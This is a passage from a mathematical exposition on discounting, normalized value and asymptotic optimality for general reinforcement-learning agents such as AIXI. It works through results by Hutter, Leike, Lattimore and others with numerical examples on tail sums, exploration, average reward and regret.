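With a fixed lifetime m, V_t is the plain average of the rewards from step t to step m. After step m, both U_t and Γ_t are zero, so their ratio is undefined. Hutter avoids this case by requiring every tail sum to be positive. Leike allows it and sets V_t = 0 whenever Γ_t = 0.

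This number does not affect any earlier value. At step m, all the remaining weight falls on the current reward, so w_m = 1 and the recursion gives V_m = r_m whatever V_{m+1} is.

Rounding can produce the same undefined ratio even when the true tail sum is positive. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.95^t rounds to zero after about 14,500 steps. From then on, a program that computes U_t and Γ_t separately divides zero by zero, even though V_t is well defined. The recursion avoids this because it uses only the step share, which remains 0.05.

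### Computing the tail sum

The tail sum has infinitely many terms, and it may be uncomputable even when every weight is computable. For example, suppose all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3, … and run in parallel, and let γ_k = 2^(−p), where p is the number of the kth program to halt. Each γ_k can be computed by waiting for the kth program to halt, and the weights sum to at most 1.

But computing the total to any desired accuracy would solve the halting problem. Once the sum of the weights found so far came within 2^(−p) of the total, no further program with a number below p could halt, because it would add more than 2^(−p). Since no program can solve the halting problem, Γ_1 is not computable. The effective horizon is not computable either. If it were, an agent could jump ahead repeatedly by H_t(1/2), halving the remaining weight each time, to find how many terms give the total to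 any desired accuracy.

This leaves a gap in a result by Leike and Hutter. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states that an ε-optimal policy is computable if the discount weights and the environment are computable and the environment's probabilities sum to 1. The proof cuts off the future at the effective horizon, so it also needs a computable upper bound on that horizon. A computable tail sum gives such a bound whenever Γ_t is positive, and all the discounts in Leike's table have computable tail sums.

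AIXI itself is harder to compute because its mixture of environments is only lower semicomputable: a program can produce ever better lower bounds, but with no guarantee of how close they are. Leike and Hutter allow the discount weights to be lower semicomputable too, which makes Γ_t lower semicomputable as well. To test whether the optimal value exceeds a number q, they multiply both sides by Γ_t and by the probability of the history, which avoids the division. They then compare an expected weighted reward with q times those two factors.

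How the infinite sum is defined also matters, because some of AIXI's candidate environments may stop responding. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise stops forever. The recursive definition counts each reward when it arrives. For γ = 0.95, it gives V = 0.9(0.05 + 0.95V), so V ≈ 0.31. An older, iterative definition counts only rewards in histories that survive to step m, then lets m go to infinity. The environment has zero probability of running forever, so this definition gives V = 0.

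Under the recursive definition, including more steps can only increase the expected weighted reward. Programs can therefore approximate both this reward and Γ_t from below, and the ratio of the two approximations converges to the value, although the error at any given time is unknown. Leike and Hutter use the recursive definition to obtain an ε-optimal version of AIXI that a program can approximate in this sense. Under the iterative definition, including more steps can also lower the expected reward, and for at least one reference computer no such approximation exists.

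Γ_t is the same positive number for every action available after a given history, so an agent can choose an action without dividing by it. Judging whether a choice is ε-optimal still requires the tail sum. Under quadratic weights, an unnormalized loss of 0.001 is a normalized loss of 0.001 at step 1 but 0.1 at step 100.

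## When normalization changes a comparison and when it does not

Dividing by the tail sum never changes which policy an agent prefers after a given history, but it changes comparisons between values from different steps and can mislead when the policies being compared have different divisors.

### Choices at a single history

After a given history, normalization divides every policy's value by the same number, Γ_t, so it doesn't change which policy or next action is best. An agent that is unsure of its environment averages each policy's value over the candidate environments. Γ_t is the same in all of them, so dividing before or after averaging gives the same ranking of policies.

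Normalization also preserves time consistency, because at step k it multiplies all the remaining weights by the same factor, 1/Γ_k, and Lattimore and Hutter's theorem allows any such rescaling. For the quadratic weights 1/(k(k+1)), this factor is k.

Normalization affects decision rules that use the size of a difference in value, not only its sign. For example, some agents choose each action with probability proportional to e^(value/τ), where the constant τ sets how random the choice is. Suppose τ = 0.1, the weights are quadratic, and one action leads to 0.9 per step forever and the other to 0.1. At step 1, the odds of choosing the better action are about 2,981 to 1. At step 100, the unnormalized values differ by 0.008, so the odds fall to 1.08 to 1, while with normalized values they stay at 2,981 to 1.

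### The same loss at different ages

Under quadratic weights, a policy that loses 0.1 per step from step t onward loses 0.1/t in unnormalized value and 0.1 in normalized value. A policy that misses a single reward of 1 at step t loses 1/(t(t+1)) in unnormalized value and 1/(t+1) in normalized value.

| Step t | 0.1 per step, unnormalized | 0.1 per step, normalized | One missed reward, unnormalized | One missed reward, normalized |
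|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.000099 | 0.0099 |
| 1000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The permanent loss lowers normalized value by the same amount at every age, because it affects all the remaining weight. The missed reward matters less to an older agent, because one step is a smaller part of its longer effective horizon. Under geometric weights with factor 0.95, however, a missed reward of 1 lowers normalized value by 0.05 at every age.

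Under quadratic weights, a mistake whose length grows in proportion to the agent's age causes a loss of normalized value that does not shrink as the agent ages. If the agent earns 0 instead of 1 from step t to step 2t − 1, it loses half of its normalized value, whether t is 10 or 1,000.

If two policies behave identically before step t, their values at step 1 differ by

V_1 difference = (Γ_t/Γ_1) × expected V_t difference.

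Under quadratic weights, a normalized loss of 0.1 at step 100 is a loss of 0.001 when valued from step 1. To prevent this loss, an agent at step 1 would give up at most 0.002 units of its first reward, which has weight 1/2. An agent at step 100 would give up as much as 10.1 units of its current reward, which is more than it can receive in any single step.

A policy with a small loss at step 1 can therefore perform very badly later. Leike points out that a policy with the best possible value at the start acts optimally at every history it can reach, but that a nearly optimal policy can later be far from optimal. For example, under quadratic weights, a policy that earns 1 for 99 steps and then 0 forever has a value at step 1 only 0.01 below that of earning 1 throughout, but its value at step 100 is 0.

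### A ranking that reverses with age

Suppose policy A earns 1 at each of the first nine steps and 0.8 at each later step, while policy B earns 0 at each of the first nine steps and 1 at each later step. The first nine quadratic weights sum to 0.9, leaving 0.1 for all later steps.

| Policy | V_1 | U_10 | V_10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

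A leads at step 1 and B leads at step 10. The order changes because a value includes only future rewards, and by step 10 the nine rewards that put A ahead are in the past. At step 1, B's later advantage of 0.2 contributes 0.02 to the comparison, and A's early advantage contributes 0.9. Normalization does not cause the reversal, since B also leads at step 10 in unnormalized value.

The agent is also consistent. If its first action commits it to one of the two reward streams, it chooses A, and at step 10 it can no longer obtain B's rewards. If it could switch at step 10, its best plan at step 1 would be to follow A for nine steps and then B, for a value of 1, and it would carry out that plan.

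Normalization does affect how each policy's value changes between the two steps. B's unnormalized value is 0.10 at both steps because B collects nothing in between. Its normalized value rises from 0.10 to 1 because the rewards ahead are better. A's unnormalized value falls from 0.98 to 0.08, mostly because less weight remains, while its normalized value falls only to 0.8.

### Why learning theory needs the division

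An agent that starts without knowing its environment has to explore, so it cannot be optimal from the first step. Researchers therefore ask whether its value approaches the best achievable value over time. Without normalization, every policy would pass this test under a summable discount, because both values lie between 0 and Γ_t, so the gap between them is at most Γ_t, which tends to zero. For example, a policy that always takes a reward of 0 when it could take 1 has a normalized gap of 1 at every step, but its unnormalized gap under quadratic weights is 1/t, so it would count as optimal in the limit.

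Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, divide by Γ_t for this reason. They define two kinds of asymptotic optimality for a class of environments, writing V*_t for the best achievable normalized value after the agent's current history:

- A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*_t − V_t tends to 0 in every environment of the class.
- A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of these gaps over the first n steps tends to 0 as n grows, again in every environment of the class.

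The weak form allows infinitely many serious mistakes if the fraction of time they take up goes to zero. If the environment or the policy is random, the convergence must hold with probability 1.

Both definitions measure the gap on the history the policy itself produced. An agent that enters a state with no reward and no exit therefore counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better there. Lattimore and Hutter think this is probably unavoidable when an agent has to learn in environments with traps.

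### Why no deterministic policy is strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter prove that for any computable discount, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable deterministic environments.

Suppose the action "up" always gives reward 1/2 and "down" always gives reward 0. If the agent chooses down throughout a stretch of steps with more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight, its normalized value at the start of the stretch is below 3/8, which is more than 1/8 below the optimal value of 1/2. A strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often, so there is a step T after which it never does.

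A second environment is identical until the agent completes such a stretch after T, and from then on down gives a reward of 1. The policy never completes one, so its value stays at or below 1/2, whereas choosing down from any later step onward is worth at least 3/4. With geometric weights and a discount factor of 0.95, the required stretch is six downs in a row.

Leike stresses that this result covers only deterministic policies. Randomness helps because the value at each history weights the agent's future actions by their probability, so unlikely actions have little effect on it. In the example with six downs, suppose the agent chooses down independently at each step t with probability t^(−1/6) until it finds the higher reward. While down gives a reward of 0, the agent's expected normalized loss is at most half of this probability, which tends to zero. But the chance of six downs in a row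 starting at step t is about 1/t, and these chances sum to infinity, so such runs keep occurring with probability 1.

This method fails under quadratic weights because a stretch with a quarter of the weight remaining at step t lasts about t/3 steps. The chance of that many independent downs in a row shrinks so fast as t grows that only finitely many such runs occur.

### How the discount decides whether weak optimality is possible

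Weak optimality allows occasional long explorations, but Lattimore and Hutter show that no computable deterministic policy achieves it under any discount. For any such policy, one can build an environment that computes the policy's next action and gives reward 0 for that action and 1 for any other, so the policy's value is always 0 and the optimal value is always 1. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they think it unlikely.

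If the policy need not be computable, the answer depends on the discount. Under quadratic weights, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no weakly optimal deterministic policy exists. Their proof again uses two environments:

1. In the first environment, up pays 1/2 and down pays 1/4. If the agent chooses down from step t to step 2t, its normalized value is at least 1/16 below the optimum for about the first t/2 of those steps. By step 2t, this alone has lowered the average value since step 1 by about 1/64. If the agent did this infinitely often, the average gap could not tend to zero.
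2. The agent must therefore stop making such explorations after some step T. In the second environment, choosing down from step t to step 2t, for any t after T, makes down pay 1 afterward. The agent never finds this out and gets at most 1/2, while the plan of always choosing down is worth about 5/8. The gap is about 1/8 at every later step, and so is its long-run average.

The printed definition of the second environment swaps the ordinary rewards of up and down, but the calculation after it uses the rewards given here.

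For geometric weights, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal with probability 1. The agent has a fixed list of all the environments in the class and uses the first one that fits its history as its model. The true environment always fits, so the model changes only finitely many times. At step k, the agent starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/k, picking its actions uniformly at random for about log k steps. At other times it follows the best policy for its model.

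The fraction of time spent in bursts tends to zero, and bursts take up roughly 100 of the first million steps on average. Their length grows without limit, while the effective horizon of a geometric discount stays fixed, so they eventually become long enough to reveal any model error that lowers the agent's value. If such errors persisted for a positive fraction of the time, infinitely many bursts would start while such an error was present. With probability 1, the coin flips in one of those bursts would match the optimal actions and expose the error.

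The guarantee is not useful over a realistic lifetime. With a discount factor of 0.95, an error that lowers value by 0.1 may take 45 optimal actions in a row to expose. If burst length is the natural logarithm of the step count, bursts reach 45 actions only after about 10^19 steps. With two actions to choose from, the coin flips in such a burst match all 45 optimal actions about once in 3.5 × 10^13 attempts. The policy is also uncomputable, because no program can always find the first environment that fits a history.

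The results for the two discounts differ because of how long the agent must explore. A geometric agent can learn everything relevant from tests of a fixed length, which become short relative to its age, while a quadratic agent may keep needing tests as long as its whole past. Discounting affects exploration differently in bandit problems, where a far-sighted discount makes a Bayesian agent explore more. There, each pull of a lever gives some information about its payoff, whereas in a general environment the agent may have to take a long sequence of actions to discover a reward.

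Lattimore and Hutter expected their positive result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than log t, and their negative result to horizons that grow at least in proportion to t. They left the full classification open. Leike cites a later theorem by Lattimore that confirms the expected extension of the negative result for deterministic policies and so rules out every power discount. The weights e^(−√t)/√t fall between the two cases because their horizon grows like √t.

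Legg and Hutter proposed dropping the discount and instead limiting each environment's total reward to 1. According to Lattimore and Hutter, all the negative results still hold in that setting, but the positive result does not.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and Leike's version of the proof depends on normalized values.

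In one environment, the agent can always take a reward of 1/2. If it explores at step t instead, it gets no reward until at most a fraction 1/t of the discount weight remaining at step t is left. The normalized value of exploring at step t is therefore at most 1/t.

Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often in this environment. It initially assigns the environment some probability w, which never falls while the environment matches the history. Since a value of 1/2 is available there, AIXI's estimate of its value must be at least w/2. But this estimate converges to its true value, which is at most 1/t whenever it starts to explore. These bounds contradict each other once t is large, so AIXI eventually stops exploring. If another environment looks the same until then but exploration later yields 1, AIXI stays 1/2 below the optimum forever.

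### A model-free agent and general discounts

For AIQI, the agent that predicts its own returns, Kim and Lee avoid the negative results by accepting a fixed error and exploring at random. They call a policy strongly asymptotically ε-optimal if, with probability 1, the normalized gap eventually stays below any number greater than ε. AIQI takes a random action with a fixed probability at every step, and the permanent loss from this exploration is part of ε.

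For geometric discounting with a factor of 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows a random action at most once every 2,000 steps on average. It also requires rounding returns to at least 2,000 levels and using a return horizon of 149 steps. Each of the agent's predictors must learn from returns spaced at least 226 steps apart.

The theorem also requires a grain of truth, which means that AIQI's candidate predictors must include the correct one, even though the correct prediction depends on AIQI's own behavior. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. The theorem therefore does not provide an ordinary program that is optimal in all computable environments.

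Kim and Lee contrast AIQI with deterministic policies, which they say fail for every ε below 1/4. Lattimore and Hutter's proof supports this only for ε up to 1/8. With a larger ε, a policy could keep making long exploratory runs in the first environment, since these need not lower its value by much more than 1/8, and so discover the hidden reward in the second.

In an appendix, Kim and Lee extend the guarantee to other discounts whose ratio γ_{t+1}/γ_t stays below some number λ < 1 from some step onward. The tail sums then shrink at least as fast as λ^l over l steps, so the effective horizon stays bounded. The same proof works with Γ_{t+l}/Γ_t in place of γ^l, and with λ in place of γ in the limits on the agent's settings.

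The appendix misprints Γ_t as the sum of all the weights from step 1 onward. With that constant divisor, every gap would shrink to zero and the theorem would hold for any policy. The equations that follow correctly use the tail sum.

The ratio condition excludes the quadratic weights because their ratio, k/(k + 2), tends to 1. It excludes all other power weights for the same reason. It also excludes some discounts for which the proof would still work. For example, if the weights are 0.9^k at odd steps and 2 × 0.9^k at even steps, every second ratio is 1.8. But the current reward always has at least 6.7% of the remaining weight, so the tail sums still shrink by at least that fraction at each step, and the proof requires only that they shrink by at least some fixed fraction.

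| Discount | Growth of effective horizon | Weakly optimal deterministic policy | Kim and Lee's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | constant | exists, but uncomputable | applies |
| e^(−√t)/√t | like √t | not settled by these results | does not apply |
| Quadratic and power | like t | none | does not apply |
| Near-harmonic, 1/(t ln² t) | like t² for half the weight | none | does not apply |

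### Adding normalized values from different ages

Each normalized value averages over all future rewards, so adding the values from several steps counts later rewards repeatedly. The reward at step k contributes to V_1, V_2, …, V_k. Under quadratic weights, its total coefficient in the sum of these values is

γ_k (1/Γ_1 + … + 1/Γ_k) = (1 + 2 + … + k)/(k(k+1)) = 1/2.

Every reward gets the same coefficient, so the addition cancels the discount completely. If the weights are geometric with factor γ, the coefficient is 1 − γ^k, which quickly approaches 1 as k grows.

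In the reversal example, policy A's normalized values through step 9 add up to 8.1 and policy B's add up to 4.5. From step 10 onward, B gains 0.2 on A per step. The sums are equal at 22.5 after step 27, and B leads from then on. The discounted values at step 1 are still 0.98 for A and 0.10 for B.

Combining values correctly requires counting each reward once and converting everything to the same step. For example, A's value at step 1 is its average reward over the first nine steps (1) times their share (0.9), plus V_10 (0.8) times the remaining share (0.1).

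The definition of weak asymptotic optimality also takes an unweighted average of normalized gaps from different ages. This is legitimate because the average measures how often a policy is far from optimal. The average is not a discounted value and cannot replace V_1 when an agent chooses a policy at step 1.

### Dividing each policy by its own total

Normalization preserves rankings only if every policy has the same divisor. The divisors can differ when the weights depend on the states that the agent visits. Suppose each step has weight 1 while a task is running and 0 after it ends. One policy finishes in a single step with a reward of 1. Another runs for ten steps and earns 0.5 at each. Their weighted totals are 1 and 5, so the second policy ranks higher. Dividing each total by the sum of that policy's weights gives 1 and 0.5, which reverses the order.

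The ratio measures reward per step instead of total reward. It is the right measure if the agent can restart the task as soon as it ends, because ten short runs earn 10 in the time one long run takes to earn 5. If the task happens only once, the total is the right measure.

Choosing by such a ratio can also violate time consistency. Suppose the first step gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. The agent can then either take one final step with a reward of 0.3 or continue for nine steps with a reward of 0.5 each.

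| Plan | Ratio at step 1 | Ratio at step 2 | Total at step 1 | Total at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final step | 1.3/2 = 0.65 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Nine more steps | 5.5/10 = 0.55 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

An agent that maximizes the ratio plans at step 1 to take the final step, but at step 2 it continues instead. An agent that maximizes the total prefers to continue at both steps.

The same error can occur with fixed calendar weights if a policy can end the interaction. Under quadratic weights, suppose one policy earns 1 at step 1 and then ends the interaction, while another earns 0.8 at every step forever. Dividing both totals by Γ_1 = 1 gives values of 0.5 and 0.8. Dividing the first policy's total by only the weight of the step it completed gives it a value of 1, which makes ending the interaction look better than continuing.

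### Agents with different discount factors

Unnormalized values are also hard to compare between agents with different discounts. If the first reward has full weight, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 20 to an agent with γ = 0.95 and 100 to an agent with γ = 0.99. The normalized value is 1 for both. Without normalization, an agent with γ = 0.99 that earns 0.3 per step has a value of 30 and appears to outperform an agent with γ = 0.95 that earns 1 per step. Selecting a discount factor by comparing unnormalized returns therefore tends to favor factors close to 1.

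Normalization puts the two agents' values on the same scale, but the agents still weight time differently. A policy that earns 0 for 20 steps and 1 forever afterward has a normalized value of 0.36 for γ = 0.95 and 0.82 for γ = 0.99. To find out which agent has the better policy, one has to evaluate both policies with the same discount.

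## Normalized value at late times and long-run average reward

Normalized value is a weighted average of future rewards, while average reward is the limit of the plain average of past rewards. Normalized value often approaches average reward over time. Hutter worked out when this happens for rewards between 0 and 1 and summable discount weights that never increase. His proofs treat a single reward stream, such as the one a fixed policy produces in a deterministic environment, but he notes that the main results extend to random environments.

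### How horizon growth connects the two limits

As before, let A_m be the plain average of the first m rewards. Whether convergence of A_m guarantees convergence of V_k, or the reverse, depends on how fast the agent's horizon grows. Hutter measures this growth with the ratio kγ_k/Γ_k, which is the agent's age k divided by its quasi-horizon Γ_k/γ_k. He proves three theorems:

- If kγ_k/Γ_k stays bounded and A_m approaches α, then V_k also approaches α. The horizon must grow at least in proportion to age.
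- If Γ_k/(kγ_k) stays bounded and V_k approaches α, then A_m also approaches α. The horizon must grow at most in proportion to age.
- If both limits exist, they are equal, however the horizon grows.

| Weights | kγ_k/Γ_k | Average reward guarantees a limit for V_k | A limit for V_k guarantees average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95^k | 0.05k | no | yes |
| e^(−√k)/√k | about √k/2 | no | yes |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | k/(k+1) | yes | yes |
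| k^(−1.1) | about 0.1 | yes | yes |
| 1/(k ln² k) | about 1/ln k | yes | no |

Like the logarithmic average, neither limit depends on any finite stretch of rewards.

### From average reward to normalized value

The proof for horizons that grow at least linearly rewrites V_k as a combination of running averages. Let δ_j = γ_j − γ_{j+1}, which is never negative because the weights never increase. Each weight γ_i is the sum of δ_i, δ_{i+1}, δ_{i+2} and so on. Substituting this sum for each weight and collecting the terms that contain δ_j gives

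Γ_k V_k = Σ_{j≥k} δ_j (r_k + … + r_j).

The rewards from step k to step j add up to jA_j − (k − 1)A_{k−1}. Since the δ_j from step k onward add up to γ_k, this becomes

V_k = (1/Γ_k) Σ_{j≥k} jδ_j A_j − ((k − 1)γ_k/Γ_k) A_{k−1}.

The last term removes the rewards before step k, which the running averages include but V_k does not. Its coefficient is c_k = (k − 1)γ_k/Γ_k, and the coefficients in the sum add up to 1 + c_k. If every running average from step k − 1 onward is within ε of α, then V_k is within (1 + 2c_k)ε of α. The error tends to zero if c_k stays bounded, which is the condition in the theorem.

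Under quadratic weights, c_k = (k − 1)/(k + 1), so the error is always below 3ε. Under geometric weights with factor 0.95, c_k is about 50 at step 1,000. Even if every later running average is within 0.01 of α, the bound on the error in V_1000 is about 1, which is too loose to rule out any value of V_1000.

Hutter also shows that this condition cannot be weakened. For any non-increasing discount with unbounded kγ_k/Γ_k, he constructs a reward stream with average reward 0 whose normalized value never converges. The stream has bursts of reward that are short compared with the agent's age but carry about half of the remaining discount weight. For example, with a discount factor of 0.95 and bursts of 14 ones starting at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, the value is about 0.51 at the start of each burst and almost 0 once it ends.

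### From normalized value to average reward

The reverse argument writes a running average in terms of normalized values. Quadratic weights give a particularly simple formula. Solving the recursion for the current reward gives

r_k = (k + 1)V_k − kV_{k+1}.

Adding these equations from step 1 to step m and dividing by m gives

A_m = 2 × (V_1 + … + V_m)/m − V_{m+1}.

If V_k approaches α, so does the mean of the first m values, and A_m approaches 2α − α = α. In the earlier example, the rewards were 0.9, 0.1 and 1, followed by 0.6 forever, and the values were 0.70, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.60. The formula gives A_3 = 2 × 1.9/3 − 0.6 ≈ 0.67, which is the average of the first three rewards.

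For other non-increasing discounts, the coefficient of V_{m+1} in A_m has magnitude Γ_{m+1}/(mγ_m), and the coefficients of the earlier values add up to 1 plus this magnitude. The argument works if the magnitude stays bounded. For the weights k^(−1.1) it is about 10, so if the normalized values stay within 0.01 of α, the running average can still differ from α by about 0.21. For the near-harmonic weights 1/(k ln² k), it grows like ln m, so A_m can vary widely even when V_k varies little.

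The theorem that both limits are equal also covers discounts for which neither kγ_k/Γ_k nor its inverse is bounded. Hutter's example alternates between long geometric stretches and long near-harmonic stretches. Because the inverse is unbounded, kγ_k/Γ_k is small at infinitely many steps. The error bound (1 + 2c_k)ε is also small at those steps, so V_k approaches the average reward along them. If V_k converges, its limit must therefore be the average reward.

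### Reward streams that separate the two limits

Three reward streams show what can happen when a condition fails. One alternates between 1 and 0. The other two alternate runs of ones with runs of zeros, with run lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, … in one and 1, 2, 4, 8, … in the other.

| Reward stream | Running average | V_k, weights 0.95^k | V_k, quadratic weights | V_k, near-harmonic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
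| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | tends to 1/2 | alternates between 0.513 and 0.487 | tends to 1/2 | tends to 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … | tends to 1/2 | swings between 0 and 1 | tends to 1/2 | tends to 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between 0 and 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | tends to 1/2 |

For the alternating stream, geometric weights give a value of

(1 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + γ)

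just before a reward of 1, and γ/(1 + γ) just before a reward of 0. These two values repeat forever because a geometric agent always looks equally far ahead.

When the runs grow linearly, they eventually become longer than the geometric agent's horizon. A run of 91 ones starts at step 4,096, where the value under a factor of 0.95 is about 0.991. By the end of the run, the value has fallen to 0.009, while the running average has risen only from 0.494 to 0.506. Under quadratic weights, the value stays within 0.006 of 1/2 over the same steps, because the horizon at that point is about 4,000 steps and covers dozens of runs.

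A geometric agent's normalized value converges only if the rewards themselves converge. With a discount factor of 0.95, the recursion gives r_k = (V_k − 0.95V_{k+1})/0.05, so if V_k approaches α, then r_k does too. The normalized value therefore doesn't converge when rewards keep alternating between good and bad, even if the long-run average reward exists.

The stream with doubling runs is policy A's alternating-block stream from earlier, whose running average does not converge. Its normalized value under quadratic weights has no limit either, because each run carries half of the weight remaining at its start. The value of 2/3 at step 1 therefore recurs at the start of every run of ones. By the end of the run, the value has fallen to 1/3, while the running average has risen to about 2/3.

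The near-harmonic horizon grows so fast that it eventually covers many doubling runs. A run that starts at step 2^j holds only about 1/(j + 1) of the remaining weight. The value is about 0.525 at step 1,024, where a run of ones begins, and about 0.512 at step 1,048,576. The value converges slowly to 1/2, even though the average reward does not exist.

### Weights that sometimes increase

All three theorems assume that the weights never increase. Without this assumption, the normalized value and the average reward can converge to different limits. For example, if odd steps have zero weight, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has a normalized value of 0 at every step and an average reward of 1/2.

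Hutter also gives an example with positive weights whose neighboring ratios tend to 1:

γ_k = (2 + cos(π√(2k)))/k².

The cosine's cycles lengthen to match the linearly growing runs above. The cosine is mostly negative during runs of ones and mostly positive during runs of zeros, so the zeros always get more weight. The average reward is still 1/2, but the normalized value approaches a smaller number.

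Hutter gives this limit as 1/2 − 1/π ≈ 0.18, which is too low. The factor 2 + cos(π√(2k)) lies between 1 and 3, so the zeros get at most three times the weight of the ones, and the limit cannot be below 1/4. Integrating the weights over neighboring runs gives the ones and zeros shares proportional to 2 − 2/π and 2 + 2/π, so the value tends to 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34. This limit also differs from 1/2, so the example still serves its purpose.

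### Why Hutter recommends power weights

For the weights k^(−β), the ratio kγ_k/Γ_k approaches β − 1, which is positive and finite. Power weights therefore satisfy both growth conditions, and the average reward exists exactly when V_k converges. With faster-growing horizons, V_k can converge when the average does not exist, and with slower-growing horizons, the average can exist when V_k does not converge.

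Hutter recommends quadratic weights for this reason and because they need no fixed time scale, such as a lifetime m or a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. He also proved that a Bayesian agent with a growing horizon learns to act optimally in finite ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent eventually reaches every state whatever it does. Leike explains that the agent could explore such a process from scratch in a fixed number of steps, which become a vanishing fraction of its horizon as the horizon grows. With a bounded horizon, a badly chosen prior can keep the agent from exploring even in these processes.

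Despite these advantages, a linearly growing horizon still rules out weak asymptotic optimality for deterministic policies in the class of all computable environments, as discussed in the last section. The recommendation is therefore easier to defend for environments that have neither traps nor rewards hidden behind ever longer sequences of actions.

The usual way to connect discounted and average reward is to keep the agent's age fixed and move the discount factor γ toward 1. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) uses this method to turn an average-reward problem into a discounted one. Under its assumptions, the best discounted value times 1 − γ is close to the best average reward when γ is close enough to 1. For the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the normalized value at step 1 is 0.513 for γ = 0.95 and 0.5003 for γ = 0.999, and tends to 1/2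 as γ approaches 1.

Hutter objects that the designer has to choose γ in advance, that the agent cannot raise it over time without becoming inconsistent, and that the limit may not exist outside ergodic processes. Quadratic weights achieve a similar effect without the inconsistency. At step k, they have the same step share as a geometric discount with factor k/(k + 1), which approaches 1 as k grows.

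### From late values to total regret

The two limits are equal only when compared on the same reward stream, so a policy with the best discounted value need not have the best average reward. Suppose an agent's first action commits it either to 0.5 per step forever or to 1 per step for 20 steps and nothing afterward. With geometric weights and a discount factor of 0.95, the second option has a normalized value of 0.64 and the first has 0.5, so the agent chooses the second. Its late value and average reward are both 0, although the first option would have given an average of 0.5.

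Researchers measure such losses by regret, the difference between the highest expected undiscounted reward that any policy could achieve over the first m steps and the expected undiscounted reward of the policy being evaluated. Regret is sublinear if regret divided by m tends to zero as m grows. In this example, after step 40, regret grows by 0.5 per step.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved a theorem that connects late normalized values to regret, and Leike's thesis presents it again. It concludes that a policy has sublinear regret in an environment if the following conditions hold:

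- **Discount:** Every weight is positive, the weights never increase, and H_t(ε)/t tends to zero for every ε > 0.
- **Environment:** The agent can recover from earlier mistakes, in a sense defined below.
- **Policy:** The expected gap between the best achievable normalized value and the policy's own value tends to zero. This is asymptotic optimality in mean.

The expectation of V*_t, the best achievable normalized value, depends on the policy that produced the history before step t. An environment is recoverable if

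sup_π |E^{π*}[V*_t] − E^π[V*_t]| → 0 as t → ∞,

where π* is the optimal policy and the supremum is over all policies π. In words, an agent that has behaved as badly as possible until step t can still obtain nearly the same future value as one that behaved optimally from the start.

The burst example is not recoverable because its first action has a permanent effect. Without recoverability, sublinear regret may be impossible for any agent that does not know its environment. Leike uses two environments in which one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, but which action does which differs between the environments. An agent that cannot tell them apart must risk linear regret in at least one.

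### Recovery takes a growing horizon

Recoverability depends on the discount as well as the environment. Suppose an agent starts in a room where it receives a reward of 0.3 per step. In another room it would receive 1 per step, but crossing between them takes 30 steps without reward.

An agent with geometric weights and factor 0.95 values crossing at 0.95^30 ≈ 0.21 and staying at 0.3, so it never crosses. At any age, its best achievable value is 0.3 in the first room and 1 in the second. The environment is therefore not recoverable under this discount, and the optimal discounted policy has regret 0.7m − 30 once m exceeds 42.

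Under quadratic weights, starting to cross at step t has normalized value t/(t + 30), which approaches 1 as t grows, so the environment is recoverable. The optimal agent stays in the first room until step 36, then starts to cross because 30 steps are now a small enough part of its future. Its regret never exceeds 24.5. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows more slowly, so the agent waits until step 165 and its regret levels off at 114.8.

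More generally, Leike and colleagues note that if the effective horizon grows without limit, every weakly communicating decision process with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent cannot fully observe the state. A process is weakly communicating if some policy can get from any state to any other in finite expected time. They therefore give e^(−√t)/√t as an example of a discount that meets their conditions and allows recovery in such processes.

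### Testing the example sequences

| Weights | Positive and never increasing | Growth of H_t(ε) | Meets the discount conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95^t | yes | constant | yes |
| e^(−√t)/√t | yes | like √t | yes |
| t^(−β) with β > 1, and 1/(t(t+1)) | yes | like t | no |
| 1/(t ln² t) | yes | like t^(1/ε) | no |
| 1 up to step m, then 0 | zero after m | undefined after m | no |
| 1/t | yes | undefined, since Γ_t is infinite | no |

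With a fixed lifetime m, every policy has the same value after step m, so a policy can be asymptotically optimal in mean even if it earns no reward after that step. Weights that keep switching between high and very low values cause a similar problem, because an agent loses little discounted value by acting poorly on low-weight steps.

Power weights fail the horizon condition for every β above 1, because H_t(ε) is about (ε^(−1/(β−1)) − 1)t. For quadratic weights and ε = 0.1, this is 9t. Leike's proof bounds the regret after m steps by

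t_0 + ε(m − t_0 + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) H_m(ε),

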